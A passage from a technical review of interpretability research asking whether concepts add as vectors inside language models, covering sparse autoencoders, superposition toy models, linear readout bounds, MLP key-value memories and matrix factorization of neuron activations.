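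Heap and colleagues call the usual scores informative but insufficient, though they do not conclude that autoencoders are useless. They recommend that researchers routinely run a randomised network as a control and measure how abstract a feature is, as well as whether it has an explanation. By that standard, some of the BERT results are stronger than others. A factor for one word would be unsurprising in a random network. For the factor that separates uses of "left" by part of speech, layer 0 serves as a partial control, because the same factor fails to separate them there. The converted measurements appear only in the upper layers. A random network with the same architecture would be a better control than layer 0, because even random attention weights mix some context into each vector.

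Another check is to train the dictionary twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models and on two data sets. Autoencoders that use the ReLU function and a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

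By contrast, most of the atoms of Arora and colleagues had a close match in a second run. The two settings differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but there are fewer ways to choose 2,000 atoms for one vector per word than 131,000 features for billions of activations. Disagreement between dictionaries matters for the premise because concept additivity assumes one vector per concept. If two dictionaries fit equally well but split the same activation into different parts, the fit can't determine which parts are the concepts.

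A defender can answer that both dictionaries may be correct but incomplete. If a model has more features than either autoencoder has room for, each would find a different sample, and a feature found by only one of them could still be real. Dictionaries can also divide concepts more or less finely, with one using a single direction for weekdays and another using seven. Paulo and Belrose claim only that an autoencoder's features are a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a complete or universal list of the features that the model uses.

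Yun and colleagues did not report the error term, but *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) studies this difference between an activation and its reconstruction. A linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector, and another predicts over 90% of the variation in its size, so the error is not just random noise. The passages that larger autoencoders reconstruct poorly are also mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders do, so the difficulty comes largely from the text rather than from chance differences between training runs.

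The explanation of the error most favourable to the additive model is that it consists of features a larger dictionary would pick up. Engels and colleagues found this more plausible for the linearly predictable half of the error than for the rest, which they call nonlinear error. The nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. When they inserted the autoencoder's error into the model, the nonlinear part accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

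They also tested whether the encoder causes the nonlinear error, since it computes all the activations in a single pass. Replacing it with an iterative search for the weights over the same directions, which is more like the procedure used on BERT, reduced this error only very slightly. A linear transformation of the autoencoder outputs from earlier layers reduced it more. Some of the error may come from features that occupy more than one dimension, which a sum of single directions can only approximate.

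## Toy networks that store more features than dimensions

Suppose every vector in the residual stream is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions. A later layer still has to recover the weights from the sum before it can use any single feature. If there are no more directions than dimensions, and no direction is a combination of the others, only one set of weights produces a given vector. If there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights produce it, and additivity doesn't determine which is right. Recovery then also depends on how many features are active at once and how their directions are arranged.

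### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues study this problem in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input is a list of m numbers, each giving the strength of one made-up feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a vector h with only d dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

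h = Wx = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. To read that feature, the network takes the dot product wᵢ · h, adds a bias bᵢ and sets any negative result to zero. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where βᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. It gives one dimension to each of the d most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the inputs are. The version with the ReLU does the same when most features are active most of the time. Given five features and two dimensions, it stores more of them as the inputs become sparser. At 80% sparsity it stores the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

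A calculation with two equally important features and one dimension shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. If the network stores only the first feature, the best constant output for the second is its mean, and the expected loss is the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, then h = x₁ − x₂. Both readings are exact unless both features are present. Then each is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is p²/3.

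Storing both features is therefore better when p is below 4/7. When the features are always present, the loss is 0.333 for storing both and 0.083 for dropping one. When each is present a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.003 for storing both and 0.031 for dropping one. As features become rarer, the loss from dropping one shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from collisions between the two shrinks with p². When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances, the best solution switched abruptly from one arrangement to another.

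The ReLU makes the opposite pairs possible. When only one feature of a pair is active, the reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. Without the ReLU, the loss penalises negative readings as much as positive ones. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU also remove small positive readings, such as those caused by the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon.

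### Three features in a plane

Overlap costs little until several features are active together. Take three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. With no bias, the readings are as follows:

| Features active at strength 1 | Dot products with h | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
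| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first case, the ReLU removes all the interference. In the second, the two active features each reduce the other's strength by half. In the third, the vectors cancel, so h is the same as for an input with no active features.

The error arises when the features are read out of h. The interaction term for h is (w₁ + w₂) − w₁ − w₂ + 0 = 0, so features 1 and 2 add exactly. For the readings after the ReLU, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (−0.5, −0.5, 0). Claim (c), that the vector for several concepts is the sum of one vector per concept, can therefore hold exactly in a layer even when the next layer computes the wrong values for its features.

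Although the readings are halved, h still determines both strengths when no more than two features are active. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and h lies in the sector between the active features' directions. A decoder can recover both strengths exactly by identifying the sector and then solving for the two weights, but this takes more than one matrix multiplication and one ReLU.

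Elhage and colleagues found such triangles, along with opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra, when they trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. Each shape tends to occupy its own set of dimensions, at right angles to the other shapes, so most pairs of features do not interfere. The researchers suspect this tidy geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

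In the basic toy setup, features occur independently, unlike most concepts in text. In further experiments, some features always occurred together and others never did. The networks put features that occur together at right angles if there was room, and in similar directions if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged two such features into one direction representing their sum, so the two could no longer be told apart. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

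A larger example had two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features within each set always occurred together. The network made features in the same set nearly perpendicular and confined the overlap to features from different sets. Training can therefore keep interference low for combinations of features that commonly occur, but rare combinations interfere more.

### What the toy model assumes

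Elhage and colleagues show that training leads a toy network to use overlapping directions when its inputs are sparse enough. The network's first step, h = Wx, adds concepts by construction, so these experiments are not evidence that concepts add in language models.

Additivity is easily confused with sparsity and near-orthogonality. Sparsity is a property of the data, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present in any one input. Near-orthogonality means that the feature directions are almost at right angles. The triangle code is additive whether its inputs are sparse or dense, and its directions are far from perpendicular. The local code for coloured shapes, with one neuron per combination, is sparse and has exactly perpendicular vectors, but it does not represent a coloured shape as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

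Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The local code is additive if the features are "red circle", "red square" and so on.

### Interference between random directions

Nobody knows the full set of feature directions in a real model, but random directions provide a baseline. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/d. If k features are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature is a sum of k such dot products. Their variances add, so the typical size of the interference is √(k/d). With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.11.

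The readout is then about 1 for a present feature and about 0 for an absent one, with a standard deviation of 0.11 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations from each value. But if the model stores a million features and the interference is normally distributed, about three absent features will still exceed the threshold on a typical input. With 500 active features, the typical interference is 0.35, and about 76,000 absent features exceed the threshold. Weak features are harder to detect. Even when only 50 features are active, one with a strength of 0.1 can't be distinguished from the interference.

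The estimate also assumes that positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If 50 active features all overlap with a probe by +0.1, they shift its reading by 5. Overlaps with a shared sign do occur among token embeddings, which *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared in dozens of open models. In one group, mostly larger models, the cosines cluster tightly around zero. In the other, the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of these models use the same matrix for their input embeddings and output scores. Guha's use of embeddings as a stand-in for features is a hypothesis, and features could be arranged differently. A shared component also shifts the reading less than the arithmetic suggests if the readout is insensitive to it.

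### How many features a linear readout can recover

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Let z be a list of m feature strengths between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero. Linear representation means that the model's vector is Az, a sum of the columns aᵢ of a matrix A weighted by these strengths. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe, a vector bᵢ, such that

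|bᵢ · Az − zᵢ| < ε for every allowed z

where ε is the largest error one will accept. Elhage and colleagues had given easy access by the next layer as a reason to expect linear representations. Garg and colleagues show that access requires considerably more dimensions than representation does.

If the decoder can be any algorithm, classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from a few measurements, apply. A suitable A with

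d = O(k log(m/k))

dimensions allows exact recovery of every allowed z. The notation O(…) means "at most a constant times". The decoder chooses, among all lists that produce the observed vector, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This search is nonlinear, like identifying the sector in the triangle example.

For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that

d = O(k² log m)

dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of

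(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The lower bound assumes that ε is greater than k√(5k/m), which requires m to be large compared with k³. For fixed k and ε, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The difference is in how many can be active at once: the required dimensions grow roughly with the square of k instead of k itself.

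The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses each feature's own direction as its probe. If every overlap between two directions is smaller than ε/k, then the total interference from k active features is below ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d is around (k/ε)² log m.

The lower bound must also hold for cleverer choices of probe. Its proof starts from a theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. The matrix of all dot products bᵢ · aⱼ has rank at most d because the vectors have only d dimensions. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of features. A counting argument then shows that, if d is too small, some probe has large dot products with at least 2k other features. At least k of these dot products have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together.

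They prove a similar bound for the easier task of deciding only whether a feature is present. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU therefore does not improve the scaling. The limit also applies to the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, which uses both.

Features can be read out well even when their directions are far from perpendicular, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. In a plane, let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. The probes b₁ = (1, −4/3) and b₂ = (0, 5/3) read both features without error, since b₁ · a₂ and b₂ · a₁ are both zero. But both probes have length 5/3, so they amplify any noise in the vector by that factor. Garg and colleagues show that if all directions and probes must have length close to 1 and ε is small, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

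Their guarantee is demanding because it covers every combination of k features, including those in which all the overlaps have the same sign. In such a combination the interference grows in proportion to k, whereas in a typical one it grows with √k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses the typical case. Without noise, the errors on all m features stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

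d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

so the required dimensions grow only as k log m. With a million features, 50 of them active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 7,600 dimensions. For the same case, the random construction in the proof by Garg and colleagues requires more than 550,000. In 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's guarantee covers up to 26 active features.

The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. Vompa fixes the set of active features first, then draws the feature directions independently and uniformly at random. The strengths can follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions. The vector may also contain random noise, but the allowed size of the noise shrinks as 1/√(log m). The probability of success is an average over possible sets of directions, so a particular set can still fail on some combinations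 every time. A trained model has one set of directions, and text repeats the same combinations of concepts, so whether the average-case result applies depends on how training arranged the directions.

Vompa tested the theory on artificial data with up to 4,096 stored features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The predicted failure rates approached the measured ones as failures became rare. But Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, and the one comparison on a language model, Qwen3-4B, is suggestive at most. An autoencoder that extracts features one at a time raised the model's prediction loss by 0.041, compared with 0.100 for a single-pass encoder, but another iterative design did no better than the single-pass encoder.

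### Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

Even where good probes exist, a trained layer may not have learned them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the layer's probes are slightly wrong and ask which combinations of concepts would be affected most. If a probe differs from the ideal probe by a vector of length η, the additional error is at most η times the length of the sum of the concept vectors. Two unit vectors at right angles have a sum of length 1.41, while two with a cosine of 0.8 have a sum of length 1.90. Lu and colleagues therefore predict that models will fail more often on combinations of concepts with similar directions.

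Their compositional interference score uses only the vectors for the separate concepts. For each concept, they add up the absolute cosines with all the others and divide by the number of concepts, and the score is the largest result. It therefore assumes additivity without checking it against the vector for the combination. Because the cosines are absolute, the score also treats concepts that point in opposite directions as just as risky as concepts that point in the same direction, although the sum of opposite vectors is shorter and, by the argument about faulty probes, the error should be smaller.

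The first test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice" that a model translates into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers, with streams of 8 to 64 dimensions, on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands and tested them on new ones. They ranked the test commands by score and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the ranking found failures. For a random ranking, this area equals the failure rate. The ranking beat this baseline in all 11 settings where accuracy was neither too low nor too high for a reliable test. In the best-predicted case, the area was 0.459 against a baseline of 0.297. The correlations between the score and success on individual commands were weak, between −0.04 and −0.28.

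Longer commands are harder and contain more concepts, but the relationship generally persisted among commands of equal length. In 11 of 13 settings, the score correlated more strongly with success than the concepts' frequency or co-occurrence in the training data did. Another control used 75 networks that differed only in their random seed. If the angles matter beyond what the data determine, a network's own ranking should predict its failures better than the other networks' rankings do. It did so only slightly better, placing 42nd on average, where 75th is best and chance gives 38th. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the shared training data.

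In the second test, language models answered two-step questions, such as what year the writer of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, the ranking had an area of 0.873 against a baseline of 0.784, and the correlation with correctness was −0.21. Results were similar for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

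The vectors cluster by type of question, and these numbers depend on Lu and colleagues subtracting each cluster's mean before they compute the angles. Without this step, the area falls to 0.778, slightly below the baseline, and the correlation changes sign to +0.18. They explain the reversal by saying that a higher score goes with lower accuracy within each group of questions, but the groups differ in both their range of scores and their difficulty. This is reasonable, but they identified the clusters by inspecting plots, so the result needs replication with a clustering rule fixed in advance. Each vector also represents a whole question, which may involve many features, so the result is only loosely related to interference between single directions.

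The third test paired facts with languages. Lu and colleagues took the vector for a fact from an English prompt and represented each of ten other languages by a set of directions computed from ordinary text. Higher scores went with more errors in every language, with correlations from −0.29 for Dutch to −0.08 for Chinese. On Llama-3.2-3B the ranking beat the baseline in all ten languages, but on Qwen2.5-14B it failed for Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's bilingual training lets it represent facts directly in Chinese, without combining a language-neutral fact with a language. If so, the vector for a fact in Chinese need not be the sum of a fact vector and a language vector, and the angle between those two would not affect the answer.

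## MLP updates that add up to a prediction

An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its output weight matrix even in an untrained network, so only experiments on trained models can show whether the terms are meaningful.

### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's row in the first matrix is the key, which the incoming vector has to match, and its column in the second matrix is the value. Geva later co-wrote with Shafran the paper that states the additive premise.

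To find out what the keys match, they sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. In the upper layers, more patterns concerned meaning, such as a reference to a television show.

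One neuron in layer 5 responded to sentence beginnings that end in "press", whether a player presses a button or someone speaks to the press, and to a few about news or the media. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is further evidence that a single neuron rarely represents a single concept. As with the BERT factors, the evidence comes only from the strongest activations, and the annotators saw no examples for random directions as a control.

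The values are harder to interpret because each is just a column of numbers. Geva and colleagues multiplied each column by the model's final matrix to score every word in the vocabulary, then compared the top word with the word that followed the corresponding key's strongest example. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary. A random guess is a weak baseline, since a few words such as "the" follow a large share of sentence beginnings. Pairing each column with another neuron's example would be a fairer one. For 46 of the 100 columns with the most confident top words, the top word followed at least one of the key's 50 strongest examples.

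The experiment also found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once on held-out text. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's summed output was not the top word of any single column. When a column's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word.

### What single columns promote

Adding a column to the stream has a simple direct effect on the prediction. Let e_w be the row of the final matrix for word w. A term aᵢvᵢ raises the score of w by aᵢ(e_w · vᵢ), and since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores,

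p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · h) × exp(aᵢ e_w · vᵢ)

Adding a term to the stream therefore multiplies probabilities. If the term adds 0.7 to the score of "coffee" and nothing to that of "engine", it doubles the odds of "coffee" against "engine", whatever else the stream contains. The activation sets the strength of the effect, while the column fixes the ranking of words, although a negative activation reverses it. This calculation ignores normalisation and everything later layers do in response.

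Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this ranking to label 160 columns from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Annotators looked at the 30 highest-ranked words for each column and recorded any pattern that at least four of them shared. One GPT-2 column, for instance, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". The table gives the share of top words that fitted some pattern:

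| Vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors are a useful control because annotators found some patterns even in them. Real columns did clearly better, though 45% to 63% of their top words still fitted no pattern. The low figures for whole outputs exclude patterns made of stop words and punctuation. With those included, whole outputs reach 39.4% and 46%, and in GPT-2 they score higher than single columns, so the advantage of splitting the output depends on what counts as a concept.

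The terms of the sum also cancel one another considerably. In a larger GPT-2 model, Geva and colleagues examined cases where an MLP layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stayed. Among the ten largest terms, they report a minimum score for that word of −4.9, a mean of 1.3 and a maximum of 8.5. They also tested the labels by permanently raising the weight of ten columns in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

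Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, suggest that whole MLP outputs are hard to interpret because the features in them are too weak. They insert a vector into a prompt and have the model generate an explanation of it. In their main example, the explanation is "Wales" for the residual stream before an MLP layer, "British Princess" for the stream after it, and "Tesla, Car Company" for the layer's output alone. When they scale up the output, its explanation becomes "Royalty Title of a Woman". The skip connection makes the vectors add exactly, so the example concerns only whether the labels add too. Their software tries several multipliers and selects the one that gives the most meaningful explanation, which makes it easier to find a fitting label by chance.

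The main evidence for newer models comes from *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which compares the neurons of two open model families from 2024 with gated MLPs, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs. One test uses a few features to predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.876 and 0.879. But neurons in randomly initialised versions of the two models scored 0.798 and 0.837 respectively, so the test barely separates meaningful features from meaningless ones.

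Another of their measurements is more directly relevant to claim (b). Keeping only the ten largest activations in the layer preserved 16% of the output's variance in Gemma and 24% in Llama, whereas the autoencoders preserved 70% and 59%. The comparison is loose, because the autoencoders could use more than ten directions and choosing the largest activations may miss strongly negative ones. Still, a short list of neurons summarizes the sum poorly, even if each neuron is about as easy to describe as an autoencoder's feature.

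### One vector for every capital city

If an MLP's output stands for a concept or an operation, it should have the same effect in a different text. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested this on GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the final matrix to the stream after each layer, and the top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The change came from the output of layer 19's MLP, so they saved that vector.

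They then built prompts with no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the obvious next word is "China". In layers 18 to 23 they replaced the MLP's output with the saved vector. They did the same for two other tasks, turning "brown" into "Brown" and turning a verb into its past tense:

| Task | Target became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
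| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The vector usually raised the rank of the right answer, but not to first place. The average rank of the correct capital, for example, rose from about 10th to 3rd. Inserting the vector in a single layer also helped, but not enough to put the target first. The replacement removes whatever six MLP layers would have added, so the experiment does not test addition alone. In GPT-J, a larger model, the same procedure worked well for the upper-case task but only weakly for the other two.

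A constant offset requires Warsaw − Poland to equal Beijing − China, which is the same arithmetic as in the king and queen example. It also fails in similar cases. Merullo and colleagues looked in GPT2-Medium for the step from question word to answer in relations that are not one-to-one, such as a country and its language or a person and their nationality, and did not find it. The results for noun plurals, which are one-to-one, were also mostly negative.

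A single vector cannot store which capital belongs to which country, because adding it changes a given word's score by the same amount in every prompt. Suppose that with "China" in the stream the scores are 10 for "China", 6 for "Beijing" and 3 for "Warsaw", and that the vector adds 5 to every city and subtracts 3 from every country. The scores become 7, 11 and 8. "Beijing" now has the highest score, but it beats "Warsaw" only because it was already ahead. Apart from what later layers do, the saved vector can supply only the category "capital city". The model's failures fit this account. Merullo and colleagues attribute many of them to weak associations between a country and its capital, and in one case the model answered "Vienna" for Armenia.

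*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that much of a language model's vector for a word records spelling, capitalisation and other properties unrelated to meaning. Analogies between meanings work only after the vectors are projected onto a semantic subspace, a smaller set of directions within the full space. For surface properties, such as a word's first letter, a different projection gives much higher accuracy than the raw vectors. Approximate addition may therefore hold in one part of the vector but be obscured by the rest.

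### Facts as sums of partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) find the same division of labour when a model recalls a fact. They call a mechanism additive if several parts of the model each directly raise the score of the correct answer, these parts give high scores to clearly different sets of words, and their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer even if no part ranks it first on its own.

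They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the final scores are nearly linear in the stream, they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer adds to the score of any word. They could also split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject ("The Colosseum") and the part that comes from the relation ("is in the country of").

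Some heads take information almost entirely from the subject and promote facts about it whatever the question is. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads take information from the relation and promote many countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token promote many words of the right type without favouring the correct one, much like the saved vector for capitals. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" comes first because it fits both the subject and the relation. "Albania", a country unrelated to the Colosseum, comes second, and "Rome", which is related to it but is not a country, comes third.

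Chughtai and colleagues don't measure how important each mechanism is, and they call the boundaries between types of head somewhat arbitrary. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring words. They saw the same types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but preliminary results suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their additivity differs from claim (c) because they add up the contributions of the model's parts to a word's score, rather than comparing the vectors for prompts that differ in one concept at a time.

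They illustrate the idea with the task of recognising numbers divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 is subtracted. The score is then 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4, −0.5 for 9 and −1.5 for 5. Its interaction term is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the two properties contribute to the score additively. The answer is "true" only when the score is positive. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, the answer has an interaction term of 1. A model can therefore require both conditions using only sums, as long as it picks the highest score at the end.

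This method cannot compute some combinations of properties. Suppose the answer should be "true" when exactly one of two properties is present. The score must then be positive when either property appears alone, and negative when both or neither appear. The two positive scores have a positive sum and the two negative scores have a negative sum, but if the score is additive, these sums must be equal. A model that solves such a task must therefore produce a nonzero interaction term somewhere before the final choice.

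### How much of an MLP layer a matrix can replace

MLP layers are an obvious place for such interactions to arise, and one can look for them by checking how far a layer departs from a linear map. Let h be the vector that enters the layer after normalisation, and write

MLP(h) = Mh + c + r(h)

where M is the best-fitting matrix, c a constant and r the remainder. Taking the interaction term of both sides cancels the constant and leaves

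I(output) = M I(input) + I(r)

If two concepts add in the input, then I(input) is zero and any interaction in the output comes from the remainder. A layer with no remainder would preserve additivity, but a single matrix could replace it. The premise about features is therefore in tension with the purpose of the layer, because the more exactly an MLP maps sums to sums, the less it computes beyond a linear map. A remainder doesn't always mean that features interact, though, since a layer could apply a separate nonlinear function to each feature and add the results.

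An informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, applied a similar test to learned features. The experimenter used one autoencoder for the stream before each MLP layer and another for the layer's output, and fitted every output feature as a weighted sum of input features. This fit was almost as good as a small MLP's, by an arbitrary cut-off, for 78% of the features in layer 1 and 96% to 99% in layers 2 to 5. Many of the worst exceptions had unusually large activations on the first few tokens of a text.

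One output feature in layer 1 responds to three adjectives:

output = 0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

The formula is easy to understand, but it provides little evidence about additivity, because a single token is never two of these words at once. Any rule that assigns each word its own value can take this form. Another output feature responds to "said" when no quotation precedes it, and equals 0.68 times a general "said" feature minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" after a quotation. These two inputs can occur together. But if the second occurs only where the first does, as the experimenter's account implies, only three of the four combinations in the interaction term arise, and two weights can fit those three whatever the layer computes.

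Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced whole layers. For each layer he fitted M and c on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, put the linear map in place of the MLP and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. The table shows the cheapest and the most expensive layer among those he tested in each model:

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
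|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with a perplexity increase of under 4%, but his own figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this. A small increase may mean that the layer is nearly linear, or that it contributes so little to the stream that any reasonable substitute would do. Deleting the layer would help to distinguish these explanations, and Balogh lists the lack of a comparison with pruning as a limitation. Perplexity also rises quickly when several layers are replaced together. Replacing twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised it by 246% before any retraining.

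His strongest claim is that the original MLPs in four of these layers were harmful, because replacing them and then retraining the model lowered its perplexity by 10.2%. But retraining the model with its original MLPs lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that mixed the MLP and the linear map did better, lowering it by 17.3%.

The averages also obscure a skewed distribution. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on the worst 5% of tokens. Balogh listed 221 vocabulary items whose loss rose most in one sample of Wikipedia and found almost no correlation (0.041) with their increases in another. He concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on the context, not the word. Interaction between words and their contexts would produce this result, but selecting items for their large increases would weaken the correlation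 anyway.

In Pythia-2.8B, the model in which Chughtai and colleagues found additive recall, replacing any one of nine consecutive middle layers raises perplexity by less than 4%, while replacing layer 0 multiplies it by six. Earlier studies that they cite found that early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and store them at its last token. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone implies basketball, so looking up "Michael Jordan" requires both names together. Early layers therefore plausibly produce interactions that later layers can treat as single features. However, replacing layer 0 in GPT-2 Large raises perplexity by only 1.77%.

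To explain why MLPs are so nearly linear, Balogh points to bilinear layers, which perform well in language models without any activation function. But these layers are not linear, because each neuron multiplies two dot products, (g · h)(u · h). If h is the sum of concept vectors p and q, the interaction term relative to an input of zero is (g · p)(u · q) + (g · q)(u · p). The gated MLPs in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 contain the same kind of product. GPT-2 and Pythia have ungated MLPs, so the near-linearity measured in some of their layers may not carry over to gated models.

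## Features found from neurons that fire together

Single neurons are poor units for describing an MLP layer, so Shafran and colleagues use groups of neurons. They record a layer's activations on many tokens and search for sets of neurons that fire together, treating each recurring pattern as a feature. They test the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2.

### The factorization

Write the activations of a layer's neurons on one token as a column of numbers, and put the columns for n tokens side by side. This gives a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) approximates A by a product of two smaller matrices:

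A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Z has k columns, one for each feature, and the researcher chooses k. Column zⱼ lists how strongly each neuron takes part in feature j. The entry of Y in row j and column t is the weight of feature j on token t. No weight is negative, so the approximation can only add features. Shafran and colleagues chose this constraint because Lee and Seung had shown in 1999 that non-negative factorization tends to split data into parts, such as the eyes and noses in images. Shafran and colleagues let the entries of Z have either sign because the activations in many MLP layers do.

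Most of the tests use 200 sentences that the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote, ten for each of 20 concepts. The matrix A therefore has at most a few thousand columns, and k ranges from 100 to 400.

Both Z and Y are unknown, so the algorithm starts from random numbers and improves each in turn. The numbers in Z come from a normal distribution and those in Y from the interval between 0 and 1. (The main text of the paper swaps the two, but this would give Y negative entries, and the appendix has them the right way round.) Each round has three steps. With Y held fixed, the best Z follows from least squares:

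Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The algorithm then keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature. For the smaller GPT-2 the share is 5%. Finally, with Z held fixed, the algorithm multiplies each weight in Y by a factor:

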